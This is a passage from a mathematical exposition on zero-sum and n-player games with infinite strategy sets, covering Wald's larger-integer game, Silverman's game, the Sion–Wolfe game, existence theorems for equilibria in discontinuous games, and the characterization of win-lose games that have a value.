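and the distance between two strategies of player 1 is defined in the same way. A strategy set is precompact if for every ε above 0 it has a finite subset $F$ such that every strategy lies within ε of some member of $F$. Wald's name for this property was conditional compactness. As Takahashi reports, Wald showed in a 1950 book that a bounded zero-sum game has a value if one player's strategy set is precompact, and that the other player's set is then precompact as well.

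The first part follows from the theorem for one finite player. Let $F$ be a finite set that approximates player 2's strategies to within ε. If player 2 may use only $F$, the game has a value $v_F$. Player 2 can hold player 1 to $v_F$ by staying inside $F$, so the upper value of the full game is at most $v_F$. Player 1 can guarantee nearly $v_F$ against $F$. Every other strategy of player 2 gives a payoff within ε of that from some member of $F$, so player 1 can guarantee nearly $v_F - ε$ against all of them. The upper and lower values therefore differ by at most ε, and since ε can be arbitrarily small, they are equal.

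For the second part, we describe each of player 1's strategies by its payoffs against the members of $F$, and divide the range of possible payoffs into intervals of length ε. There are only finitely many ways to assign an interval to each member of $F$. Two strategies with the same assignment differ by at most ε against $F$, and so by at most 3ε against anything player 2 might do. If we group strategies by assignment, one strategy from each group is therefore enough to approximate them all. This also explains why finiteness on one side is sufficient, since player 1's infinite set is precompact whenever player 2 has only $m$ strategies.

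The larger-integer game meets the condition if the player with the larger integer wins 1 divided by the smaller integer, so that 7 against 4 wins 0.25. For two integers $m < m'$, both win the same amount against any integer below $m$. Against $m$ or anything larger, neither can win or lose more than $1/m$, so their payoffs differ by at most $2/m$. The integers from 1 to 200 therefore approximate all the others to within 0.01, and the game has a value, which is 0 by symmetry. If both players name $N$, neither can gain more than $1/N$ by changing. There is still no exact equilibrium, because an opponent who knows a player's mixed strategy can name an integer large enough to win a positive amount on average.

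In the original game the stakes do not shrink. If $m < m'$, then against the reply $m'$ the strategy $m$ loses 1 and $m'$ ties, so the two strategies are at least 1 apart. If $m' > m+1$, the reply $m+1$ beats $m$ and loses to $m'$, so the distance is 2. For any ε below 1, each integer therefore approximates only itself, and no finite set approximates them all.

A game can fail this test and still have a value. The game where player 1 wins 1 by matching player 2's integer has value 0, although any two integers are also at distance 1 in it, because guessing one of them wins against it and fails against the other.

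Takahashi used precompactness to solve stochastic games, in which the players move among finitely many positions, play a game at each one, and stop after each round with probability at least $p_0$. Takahashi added the value of the next position to each immediate payoff, then cut the strategy sets into finitely many small pieces. Errors build up from round to round, but the chance of stopping limits the total, so strategies within ε of the best at each position are within $ε/p_0$ of the best in the whole game. With a 10% chance of stopping, the error grows at most tenfold.

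In statistics the compactness condition often fails because the unknown quantity, such as the mean of a normal distribution, has no specified limits. Wald noted that restricting the quantity to a closed, bounded range usually makes the set of possible distributions compact, and he thought this would often be acceptable in applications. In his 1949 paper he nevertheless dropped the condition for discrete data and replaced it with a weaker one for continuous data.

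### More than two players

Games with more than two players, or with payoffs that do not add up to zero, have no value in general, but one can still ask whether they have an ε-equilibrium. Stef Tijs studied this question for games with large strategy sets in *Nash Equilibria for Noncooperative n-Person Games in Normal Form* (1981). *Unified approach to approximate solutions in games and multiobjective programming* (Patrone and Tijs, 1987) uses a theorem of Tijs to describe when a finite subset can replace an infinite strategy set without losing all the approximate solutions.

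One condition that allows the replacement is weaker than precompactness. Suppose each player $i$ has a finite set $F_i$ of strategies such that, for every strategy $a$ of player $i$, some $b$ in $F_i$ gives player $i$ a payoff within ε of $a$'s or better, whatever the others do. By Nash's theorem, the finite game in which each player $i$ is limited to $F_i$ has an equilibrium, and this is an ε-equilibrium of the full game. If player $i$ could gain more than ε by switching to $a$, then switching to the corresponding $b$ would also bring a gain, which is impossible at an equilibrium of the finite game. A mixed deviation can't gain more than ε either, because its payoff is an average of the payoffs from pure deviations.

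A bounded game therefore has an ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0 if all its players but one have finitely many strategies. The other players' pure strategies combine in only finitely many ways, so each strategy of the infinite player again gives a finite list of payoffs. Cutting the payoff range into intervals of length ε sorts these lists into finitely many groups. Keeping one strategy from each group, along with all the other players' strategies, leaves a finite game whose equilibria are ε-equilibria of the original. The infinite player may have no exact best reply, as in the one-player game that pays $1 - 1/n$, so in general ε cannot be reduced to 0. If a second player also has infinitely many strategies, some further condition is needed, since Wald's game has two such players and no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

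This condition requires only that $b$ is not much worse than $a$, whereas precompactness requires the two to be similar. A strategy that differs greatly from everything in $F_i$ can still be safe to discard because it is bad.

### Silverman's game

A penalty for naming too large a number can make almost all the integers bad in this way. Heuer and Leopold-Wildburger describe Silverman's game in *Fibonacci-Type Sequences and Minimal Solutions of Discrete Silverman Games*. Each player chooses a number from a given set, and equal numbers tie. If the numbers differ, the player with the larger one wins 1 if it is less than $T$ times the smaller, and loses $\nu$ otherwise. The number $T$ is the threshold and $\nu$ the penalty. According to Heuer, David Silverman introduced a version in the 1970s with the positive integers and a penalty of 1.

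Let both players choose from the positive integers, with a threshold of 3 and a penalty of 2. Then 5 beats 2, but 6 loses 2 to it. Suppose a player names 1, 2 and 5 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The table gives that player's payoff from each of the three integers, and the average, against every integer the opponent could name:

| Opponent names | Payoff from 1 | Payoff from 2 | Payoff from 5 | Average |
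|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 to 14 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1.25 |
| 15 or more | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The average is never negative, so the strategy guarantees at least 0. The game is symmetric, so the opponent can also guarantee at least 0 with the same strategy. The value is therefore 0, and the game has an exact equilibrium in which both players use this strategy.

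Discarding inferior integers leaves these three. Naming 1 is at least as good as naming any integer from 6 upwards. Against 1 or 2, naming 6 or more loses 2, while naming 1 ties or loses only 1. Against 3 or more, naming 1 wins 2, the highest payoff in the game. Among the remaining integers, 1 to 5, naming 5 always does at least as well as naming 3 or 4. The game on 1, 2 and 5 resembles rock-paper-scissors: 2 beats 1, 5 beats 2, and 1 beats 5, but the last win is worth 2 instead of 1. With a penalty of 1, all wins are worth the same, and the players should name 1, 2 and 5 with probability 1/3 each.

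With the penalty of 2, no other strategy guarantees 0. Any integer outside the three loses on average to the strategy in the table, so an optimal strategy cannot use it. If an optimal strategy gives 1, 2 and 5 the probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_5$, then doing no worse than 0 against each of the three requires

$$p_2 \ge 2p_5, \qquad p_5 \ge p_1, \qquad 2p_1 \ge p_2.$$

Together these give $p_2 \ge 2p_5 \ge 2p_1 \ge p_2$, so all three are equalities and the probabilities must be 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

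Silverman's game is not precompact. If the opponent plays the larger of two different integers, playing that same integer ties, while playing the smaller one either loses 1 or wins 2. Any two strategies are therefore at least 1 apart, just as in Wald's game. Silverman's game is solvable because very large integers are poor strategies. The theorem of Dulmage and Peck covers it for the same reason, since against any integer $n$, every integer from $3n$ upwards earns −2, the lowest possible payoff.

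The same method works for any whole-number threshold $T$ of at least 2, provided the penalty is at least 1. Naming 1 is then at least as good as naming any integer $T(T-1)$ or greater. The integers below that bound form a finite symmetric game, and Raghavan, in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, shows that every such game has value 0 and that the players have the same optimal strategies. An exact equilibrium therefore exists even with a threshold of one million, where the rules differ from those of the larger-integer game only when one integer is at least a million times the other.

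Heuer and Leopold-Wildburger studied the more general case in which the two players may choose from different discrete sets. When the penalty exceeds 1, removing inferior strategies leaves a finite game. Some of these finite games have two strategies for each player, and the rest fall into eight families. For the four families with an odd number of strategies, they proved that each player has a single optimal strategy, which uses every remaining number. The probabilities come from Fibonacci-like sequences, in which each term depends on the two before it.

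Whether a solution exists depends on the discreteness of the choices as well as the penalty. Heuer reports work by Ronald Evans showing that when players choose from an open interval of real numbers, optimal strategies exist only under very stringent conditions on the threshold and penalty. However narrow the open interval, a player can always go slightly above the opponent's number.

### Keeping best replies within bounds

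The argument for discarding large integers compares strategies against every possible reply, which is more than necessary, because an equilibrium of a finite game involves only replies from that game. Suppose each player $i$ has a finite set $F_i$ such that, whenever the others choose from their own finite sets, whether or not they randomize, player $i$ has a best reply in $F_i$. The game restricted to these sets has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. Nobody can gain by leaving the sets, so this equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. A requirement of this kind is a boundary condition that keeps the players from moving to ever larger choices.

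Other boundary conditions depend on the size of the payoffs. *Solutions for Zero-Sum Two-Player Games with Noncompact Decision Sets and Unbounded Payoffs* (Feinberg, 2017) gives conditions for solutions when the payoff function is inf-compact or sup-compact, and illustrates them with a number guessing game. A function is inf-compact if the choices that keep it at or below any given level form a compact set. On the integers, compact sets are finite, so for a player who wants a low payment, the payment must grow without limit as the integers grow, which rules out bounded payoffs. Dulmage and Peck's condition is the counterpart for bounded payoffs, since it requires the payoffs from distant choices to approach the worst the player could get.

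In the larger-integer game, the best-reply condition fails for every choice of finite sets. If $N$ is the largest integer in these sets, a player can name $N$, and the opponent's best replies are all larger than $N$.

In Silverman's game with threshold 3, the condition holds when the penalty is at least 1, with the integers from 1 to 5 as the finite set. With a penalty below 1 it fails for every finite set. Against the largest integer $N$ in the sets, naming $N+1$ wins 1, while no integer up to $N$ wins more than the penalty. Yet an equilibrium may still exist. With penalty $\nu$, the natural candidate is to name 1, 2 and 5 with probabilities in the ratio $1 : \nu : 1$. This strategy earns exactly 0 against each of those three integers and a positive amount against 3, 4 and everything from 15 upwards. Against the integers from 6 to 14 it earns

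$$\frac{\nu^2 + \nu - 1}{2 + \nu},$$

which is at least 0 when $\nu$ is at least $(\sqrt{5}-1)/2$, about 0.618. For penalties between 0.618 and 1 the game therefore has an equilibrium on 1, 2 and 5, although the best reply to a 5 is to name a larger integer. The equilibrium survives because the opponent names 5 too rarely for this to pay.

With a penalty of 0.5, the candidate names 1, 2 and 5 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. An opponent who names 6 gains 0.1 on average against it, so any solution must involve other integers. In *Silverman's game on discrete sets*, Evans and Heuer (1992) found explicit optimal strategies for the game in which both players choose from the same discrete set, except in some cases where the penalty is too close to zero.

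## When do compactness and continuity guarantee an equilibrium?

Compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs guarantee an equilibrium even when players have infinitely many strategies, as Gerard Debreu, Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952. Every finite game has both properties in mixed strategies. Few countable games have both, and a game with only one of them may have no equilibrium.

Compactness and continuity both depend on which strategies count as near one another. If the strategies are prices or positions on a line, we can measure nearness by ordinary distance. The set of numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, is compact. If we remove 0, it is no longer compact, because the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on doesn't converge to anything in the set. A payoff function is continuous if small changes in the players' strategies change the payoff only slightly, even when several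 players change at once.

### The theorems of 1952

Every game with finitely many players, compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. It also has one in pure strategies if the strategy sets are convex and each player's payoff is quasiconcave in that player's own strategy, which means that a strategy lying between two others is never worse than both.

Mixed strategies over an infinite set require infinitely many dimensions, whereas the theorem of Kakutani that Nash used in 1950 covers only finitely many. Kakutani's theorem concerns a map that sends each point $x$ of a compact convex set to a nonempty convex subset $\Phi(x)$. If the map respects limits, so that a limit of image points belongs to the image of the limit, then some point lies in its own image. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, extended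 this to infinitely many dimensions in three steps:

1. Fix a small tolerance. By compactness, there are finitely many points such that every point of the set lies within the tolerance of one of them. The mixtures of these points form a finite-dimensional set.
2. Send each point $x$ of this smaller set to all the points in it that lie within the tolerance of $\Phi(x)$. By Kakutani's theorem, some point lies within the tolerance of its own image.
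3. Let the tolerance shrink to 0. By compactness, the points found in this way accumulate around some point of the original set. The map respects limits, so that point lies in its own image.

To apply this to games, Glicksberg used a notion of nearness in which mixed strategies converge if the average of every continuous function under them converges. Choosing 0.5 for certain is then close to choosing 0.501 for certain, although the absolute differences between their probabilities add up to 2. In this sense of nearness, the mixed strategies over a compact set also form a compact set.

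Expected payoffs are continuous too. On compact sets, a finite sum of products $f(x)g(y)$ of continuous functions can approximate any continuous payoff $u(x,y)$ as closely as desired. When the players randomise independently, the average of each product is the product of the two averages. The sets of best replies therefore have the properties that Nash's 1950 proof requires, and the rest of that proof applies.

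### Why countable games rarely qualify

In the larger-integer game, the integers are only names for strategies, and the general definition of a game doesn't make 7 nearer to 8 than to 1,000. If every strategy is isolated from the others, a sequence converges only if it eventually stays at one strategy, so only finite sets are compact.

We could define nearness differently, for instance by declaring that the sequence 2, 3, 4, ... converges to 1. The integers would then form a compact set, but continuity would require the payoff from naming $n$ to approach the payoff from naming 1 as $n$ grows. This fails when the opponent names 5, because naming a large integer wins and naming 1 loses. No other definition of nearness can meet Glicksberg's conditions either, because the game would then have an equilibrium, and it has none.

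### Adding infinity as a strategy

Some games lack an equilibrium only because a limiting strategy is missing. Let a player who names $n$ against $m$ receive

$$\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n}.$$

The game is zero-sum, and naming a larger integer always gives a higher payoff. A player who names $n$ loses less than $1/n$ whatever the opponent does, so the value is 0, but no strategy guarantees it. For any mixed strategy, the average $A$ of $1/n$ is positive, so an opponent who names an integer above $1/A$ wins on average.

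Now suppose the players can also name infinity, with $1/\infty$ equal to 0. The strategies then correspond to the numbers 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which form a compact set. The payoff is the difference between two of these numbers, so it is continuous. In the only equilibrium, both players name infinity. The new strategy hardly changes the game, because naming 1,000 earns only 0.001 less than naming infinity, whatever the opponent does.

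We can add infinity to the larger-integer game in the same way, letting it beat every integer and tie with itself. Both players naming infinity is then an equilibrium, since switching to an integer would turn a tie into a loss. But the payoff is discontinuous at $(\infty,\infty)$ whatever value we assign there, because the pairs $(n+1,n)$, $(n,n)$ and $(n,n+1)$ all approach that point as $n$ grows, while player 1's payoffs at them stay at 1, 0 and −1 respectively.

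This payoff also determines the value of the extended game. If player 1 receives $c$ and player 2 receives $-c$ when both name infinity, with $c$ between −1 and 1, then both naming infinity is still an equilibrium, and the value is $c$. So this is a different game, and its solution doesn't show how to play the original, where either player could still gain 1 by naming the integer after the opponent's.

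Adding infinity to the integer-matching game, where player 1 wins 1 by naming player 2's integer, may not create an equilibrium. If two infinities count as a match, infinity acts as one more integer, and player 2 still has no strategy that concedes 0. If they do not count as a match, player 2 can concede 0 by naming infinity, and the game has an equilibrium. The strategy sets are compact in both versions, so compactness alone does not guarantee an equilibrium.

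### The Sion–Wolfe game

The matching game at least has a value. The 1957 game of Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe has none, although its strategy sets are compact. Player 1 chooses a number $x$ from 0 to 1, player 2 chooses a number $y$ from 0 to 1, and player 1 receives

$$K(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y < x \text{ or } y > x + \tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{if } y = x \text{ or } y = x + \tfrac12,\\ -1 & \text{if } x < y < x + \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

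Player 2 therefore wins by choosing a number that exceeds player 1's by no more than 1/2. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* gives the lower value as 1/3 and the upper value as 3/7, and relates the game to military contests in which two commanders divide their forces between two battlefields and one has a head start.

The game contains a copy of Wald's. If both players choose numbers below 1/2, the larger number wins, so 1/2 − 1/3, 1/2 − 1/4, 1/2 − 1/5 and so on behave exactly like the positive integers. Both players can also choose the limit, 1/2, but it does not work as an infinitely large integer would. Player 1 turns a win against 1 into a tie by moving from just below 1/2 to 1/2 itself, and player 2 turns a win against 0 into a tie by doing the same. Each player therefore wants to be closer to 1/2 than the other without reaching it.

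Player 1 can guarantee 1/3 by choosing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. To see that no strategy guarantees more, let $F$ be the probability that player 1 chooses a number below 1/2.

- If $F$ is at most 1/3, player 2 chooses 1. Only numbers below 1/2 beat it, so player 1 receives at most 1/3.
- If $F$ is greater than 1/3, player 2 chooses a number so close below 1/2 that player 1's number is still smaller with probability greater than 1/3. Player 1 then loses with that probability and receives less than 1/3.

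The second case uses countable additivity, just as the argument for Wald's game does.

Player 2 can limit player 1 to 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Player 1 can get at least this much against any strategy of player 2. If player 2 chooses 1 with probability at most 4/7, player 1 can choose 1, which beats every other number, and receive at least 3/7. Suppose instead that player 2 chooses 1 with probability greater than 4/7, and let $G$ be the probability that player 2 chooses a number strictly between 0 and 1/2.

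- If $G$ is at most 1/7, player 1 chooses 0, wins with probability greater than 4/7 and loses with probability at most 1/7.
- If $G$ is greater than 1/7, player 1 chooses a number close enough below 1/2 to beat more than 1/7 of player 2's probability, in addition to beating 1. The other choices have probability below 2/7, so player 1 receives more than 3/7.

The gap between the two values in the Sion–Wolfe game is 2/21, or about 0.095, compared with 2 in the larger-integer game. An ε-equilibrium would require the two values to be within 2ε of each other, so the Sion–Wolfe game has none with ε below 1/21.

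Small changes to the game restore a value, but not always the same one. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* solves versions in which one or both players choose from an evenly spaced grid, and versions that replace the 1/2 in the payoff rule with another number:

| Version | Value |
|---|---|
| Both players use a grid with an even number of steps, at least 4 | 2/5 |
| Both players use a grid with an odd number of steps, at least 5 | 3/7 |
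| Only player 1 uses a grid, with an even number of steps | 1/3 |
| Only player 2 uses a grid, with an even number of steps | 3/7 |
| No grid, and a number between 1/2 and 1 replaces 1/2 in the rule | 1/3 |
| No grid, and a number between 1/3 and 1/2 replaces 1/2 in the rule | 1/2 |

If only one player uses a grid, the other can always come closer to 1/2 from below, and this determines whether the game has the lower or the upper value. On an odd grid, no two points are exactly 1/2 apart, so one might reduce the 1/2 in the rule to the nearest available distance. The grid game then has value 1/2 (last row) however fine the grid is, even though its payoff rule approaches the original as the grid gets finer. This is above both values of the original game, so the value of a finite approximation need not lie between them.

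### Infinitely many players

A game can also be infinite because it has infinitely many players. If each player has finitely many pure strategies, the combinations of mixed strategies still form a compact set, provided that nearness depends on only finitely many players at a time. According to *Symmetry equilibria and approximate equilibria in games with countably many players*, Bezalel Peleg showed in 1969 that such games have an equilibrium if payoffs are continuous in a suitable sense.

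Peleg also gave an example with discontinuous payoffs and no equilibrium. Countably many players each choose 0 or 1. Those who choose 0 receive 0. Those who choose 1 receive 1 if only finitely many players choose 1, and −1 otherwise. No single player can change whether the number of 1s is finite. If players randomise independently, the probability that this number is finite is either 0 or 1, by Kolmogorov's zero–one law. If the probability is 1, every player strictly prefers choosing 1, so in equilibrium infinitely many would do so, which is a contradiction. If it is 0, every player strictly prefers choosing 0, so in equilibrium nobody would choose 1, which is also a contradiction.

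The game does have an ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0. For example, if every player chooses 1 with probability 0.01, infinitely many do so with probability 1. Each player receives −0.01 on average and could gain only 0.01 by switching to 0. But *A note on discontinuity and approximate equilibria in games* points out that the game lacks a stricter kind of approximate equilibrium, the perfect ε-equilibrium. It constructs another game with no perfect ε-equilibrium, where one player's payoff function is discontinuous at only one point.

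Voorneveld (2010), in *The possibility of impossible stairways*, constructed a class of games with countably many players, each with finitely many actions, that have no pure or mixed equilibrium. The players always want to leave the part of the strategy space they are in, and once outside it they want to go back. Voorneveld also showed that players with identical payoffs may minimise those payoffs by playing dominant strategies, which are best whatever the others do. For example, suppose everyone receives −1 if infinitely many players choose 1, and 0 otherwise. No single player's choice changes the payoff, so 1 is always a best choice, and if all choose it, all receive −1.

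Repeating a game can help guarantee an approximate equilibrium. In *Equilibria in Repeated Games with Countably Many Players and Tail-Measurable Payoffs*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2021) allowed countably many players, each with finitely many actions, and proved that the repeated game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0 if its payoffs are tail-measurable. This means that changing the actions in finitely many rounds does not affect the payoffs.

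### Conditions that allow payoffs to jump

Discontinuous payoffs are common in economics. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same good, and customers buy from the cheaper one or split evenly if the prices are equal. A firm loses all its customers as soon as its price rises above its rival's. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) surveys results that still give an equilibrium in such games. These results require compact strategy sets and restrict how payoffs may jump.

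In 1986 Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin gave three such restrictions for strategy sets like intervals. As Reny explains them, first, players must lose almost nothing by choosing at random within a small enough neighbourhood of a strategy, whatever the others do. Second, payoffs may jump only along finitely many lines, such as the line where two prices are equal. Third, the sum of all players' payoffs may not fall suddenly in the limit, so if one player's payoff jumps down, the others together must gain at least as much. If a game meets these conditions, every limit of equilibria on ever finer grids is an equilibrium of the full game.

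The Sion–Wolfe game meets the last two conditions because its payoffs jump only along two lines and always sum to 0. It fails the first condition at the ends of the interval. If player 2 chooses 1/2, player 1 ties by choosing 0 but loses by choosing any slightly larger number.

*On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria* (Reny, 1999) replaced these restrictions with a single condition, better-reply security. A player can secure an amount at a choice of strategies $x$ if some strategy earns that player at least that much even when the others deviate slightly from $x$. A game is better-reply secure if, whenever $x is not an equilibrium and payoffs converge along a sequence of choices approaching $x$, some player can secure more at $x$ than that player's limiting payoff. The limiting payoffs may differ from the payoffs at $x$ itself. A better-reply secure game has a pure equilibrium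 if its strategy sets are compact and convex and its payoffs are bounded and quasiconcave in each player's own strategy. Applied to the mixed extension, the theorem gives a mixed equilibrium.

Reny's survey illustrates better-reply security with an auction in which the higher of two bidders wins and pays their own bid, and a coin toss settles ties. Each bidder privately values the object at an amount drawn uniformly from 1 to 3. Suppose both bid 1 if their value is above 2 and $1 - 1/n$ otherwise. Each bidder's expected payoff is then $5/8 + 1/(8n)$. In the limit both always bid 1, so bidders with high values no longer outbid those with low values, and each bidder's expected payoff is only 1/2. Both payoffs jump down, which Dasgupta and Maskin's condition on the sum of payoffs rules out. But a bidder who always bids 9/8 would expect at least 3/4 against any strategy close enough to always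 bidding 1, which is more than 5/8, as better-reply security requires.

The larger-integer game with infinity added is also better-reply secure in mixed strategies. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 name infinity. Player 1 can secure any amount below $1-q$ by naming infinity, and player 2 can secure any amount below $1-p$ in the same way. Limiting payoffs always add up to 0. The two bounds add up to more than 0 unless both players are certain to name infinity, so in every other case at least one player can secure more than their limiting payoff.

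In zero-sum games, better-reply security follows from a simpler condition, payoff security, which requires that each player can secure nearly their current payoff at every choice of strategies. But the condition must hold in mixed strategies. Carmona (2003), in *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games*, showed that the Sion–Wolfe game is payoff secure in pure strategies but that its mixed extension is not. For example, suppose player 2 chooses 1/2 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. Player 1 can get 2/3 by choosing 0. If player 2 replaces 1/2 with a slightly smaller number, choosing 0 gives player 1 only 1/3. To get more than 1/3, player 1 would have to match the new number or choose one between it and 1/2, and no mixed strategy puts much probability on those numbers once player 2's new number is close enough to 1/2.

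An even weaker condition in Reny's survey also guarantees an equilibrium, and the short proof uses Nash's theorem for finite games. The condition is that every mixed choice that is not an equilibrium has a neighbourhood and a finite list of strategies such that, at each point of the neighbourhood, some player gains by switching to a listed strategy. If the game had no equilibrium, these neighbourhoods would cover all mixed choices. By compactness, finitely many of them would suffice, and their combined lists would be finite. By Nash's theorem, the finite game with only the listed strategies has an equilibrium, at which no player can gain by switching to a listed strategy. But this equilibrium lies in one of the neighbourhoods, so some player can gain by such a switch, which is a contradiction.

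The survey compares eleven sufficient conditions for pure equilibria and finds that those that are easier to check tend to apply less widely. All eleven assume compact strategy sets, so none applies to the larger-integer game unless one first adds limiting strategies.

### Choosing the payoffs where they jump

Payoffs often jump at ties, and the rule for settling ties may be somewhat arbitrary. When two firms charge the same price, for example, customers' preferences don't require them to split evenly between the firms. Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, treated the rule for dividing payoffs as part of the solution. Their theorem starts from a set of permitted payoffs at each combination of strategies. At a jump, this set may contain all the limits of nearby payoffs and all mixtures of those limits. Suppose the strategy sets are compact metric spaces,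 each set of permitted payoffs is convex, and the permitted payoffs vary suitably with the strategies. Then some choice of permitted payoffs gives a game with a mixed equilibrium.

When infinity is added as a choice, the payoff when both players choose it can be set anywhere from −1 to 1. The larger-integer game then has an equilibrium for every such payoff, but the matching game has one only when the payoff is 0.

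The method also solves the Sion–Wolfe game, but the value depends on who wins ties. If player 1 wins all ties, player 1 always wins by choosing 1, so the value is 1. If player 2 wins all ties, the value is 0. Player 1 can guarantee 0 by choosing 0 and 1 with equal probability, and player 2 can do so by choosing 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. Neither 0 nor 1 lies between the game's original lower and upper values. In Wald's original game, by contrast, the rule for ties affects neither the lower nor the upper value.

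Carmona and Podczeck (2018), in *The conditions in the existence results for discontinuous games*, found that Reny's assumptions do not imply Simon and Zame's, nor the reverse. The two theorems also answer different questions, because only Reny's keeps the payoffs as given.

Khan and colleagues prefer to keep the payoffs and allow finitely additive strategies. They object that a sharing rule may produce equilibria in which players use strictly dominated strategies. They also argue that the tie-breaking rule in an auction is an essential part of the game, so changing it means analysing a different game. However, they acknowledge Jackson and Swinkels's 2005 result that the choice of sharing rule makes no difference in a large class of auctions.

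## Which win-lose games have a value?

If every outcome of a zero-sum game is a win for one player and a loss for the other, the game and all the smaller games inside it have a value exactly when none of them is a copy of the larger-integer game. This condition depends only on the pattern of wins and requires no notion of nearness between strategies.

Such a game is easiest to write as a table with a 1 wherever player 1 wins and a 0 wherever player 2 wins. Player 1's expected payoff is then player 1's probability of winning. A winning probability of $w$ is the same as an expected payoff of $2w-1$ when a win counts 1 and a loss −1, so the change of scale does not affect whether a game has a value. If we give ties in the larger-integer game to player 1, which changes neither its lower nor its upper value, the table is triangular:

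| | Player 2: 1 | Player 2: 2 | Player 2: 3 | Player 2: 4 | Player 2: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1: 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1: 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1: 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1: 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Deleting some strategies leaves a subgame, as long as each player keeps at least one. A subgame is a copy of the larger-integer game if player 1's strategies can be labelled $a_1, a_2, a_3, \ldots$ and player 2's $b_1, b_2, b_3, \ldots$ so that $a_i$ beats $b_j$ exactly when $i \ge j$, which gives the infinite triangle above. The rule for ties makes no difference here either, because if player 1 names only even integers and player 2 only odd ones, no ties can occur and the table is the same triangle.

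### A theorem about all subgames

A win-lose game and all its subgames have a value if and only if no subgame is a copy of the larger-integer game. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) proved this for tables with finite VC dimension. Holzman proved it without that condition. The players may have uncountably many strategies.

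One direction is immediate, because a copy of Wald's game is itself a subgame without a value. The other direction is more surprising, since it means that every win-lose game without a value must contain a copy of Wald's game.

The theorem has to refer to subgames because a game can contain a copy of Wald's game and still have a value. Suppose only player 2 may also name infinity, which beats every integer. Player 2 can then always win by naming it, so the value is 0, although deleting infinity leaves Wald's game. The Sion–Wolfe game is another example if player 1 wins all its ties. Holzman does not expect any description of forbidden patterns to identify exactly which games have a value, because a harmful pattern in one part of a table may not matter if another part offers better strategies.

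By the theorem, every win-lose game without a copy has an ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0 in which the players use only finitely many pure strategies. An exact equilibrium may still not exist, as in the integer-matching game, where player 2 has no optimal strategy. Optimal strategies may also be complicated. Holzman describes a countable game in which player 1's only optimal strategy uses every row and gives some of them irrational probabilities.

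### Large finite triangles and infinite ones

A table can contain triangles of every finite size without containing an infinite one. For example, we can place triangles of sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on along the diagonal and fill the rest of the table with 0s:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
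| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every column of this game contains only finitely many 1s. The game therefore has no copy of Wald's, since an infinite triangle has infinitely many 1s in every column. The value of this game is 0 because, for any $N$, player 2 can choose with equal probability among the first columns of $N$ different triangles. Each row has a 1 in at most one of those columns, so player 1 wins with probability at most $1/N$.

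In their abstract, Hanneke and colleagues exclude triangles "of unbounded sizes", which would rule out this table, but their theorem excludes only infinite triangles, so it covers the table.

It also requires a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of columns on which the rows show every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The larger-integer game has VC dimension 1, because a row with a 1 in one column also has a 1 in every earlier column, so no row has a 0 followed by a 1. A finite VC dimension therefore does not guarantee a value alone. It isn't necessary either. In one of Holzman's examples, the columns form blocks of sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on. In a block of $n$ columns, $2^n - 1$ rows show every pattern except all 0s, and the remaining rows contain only 0s there. The VC dimension is infinite, but each column has only finitely many 1s, so there is no infinite triangle.

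### How a gap produces a triangle

Hanneke and colleagues start with a game that has no value and find an infinite triangle in it. Let $g$ be the gap between the lower and upper values. They choose mixed strategies for the two players in turn. Each new strategy for player 1 wins with probability at least the upper value minus $g/3$ against every column player 2 has used so far. Each new strategy for player 2 keeps player 1's probability of winning at or below the lower value plus $g/3$ for every row player 1 has used so far.

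Such strategies exist because the opponent has used only finitely many pure strategies up to that point. If player 2 may use only those columns, the game has a value. This value is at least the upper value of the full game, since removing columns cannot help player 2. The same argument works for player 1.

Because the VC dimension is finite, a standard result on random sampling shows that a player can replace any mixed strategy with a uniformly random choice from a list of $m$ pure strategies, possibly with repetitions, and lose at most $g/3$. The length $m$ depends on the VC dimension and on $g$, but not on how many strategies the opponent has already used.

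We now have a list of $m$ rows and a list of $m$ columns for each time 1, 2, 3, …. Any two times give two $m$ by $m$ tables, one with the later rows against the earlier columns and one with the earlier rows against the later columns. Only finitely many such pairs of tables are possible. Ramsey's theorem says that if we colour all pairs of members of an infinite set with finitely many colours, some infinite subset has all its pairs the same colour. If we colour each pair of times by its pair of tables, we get infinitely many times, any two of which give the same pair of tables.

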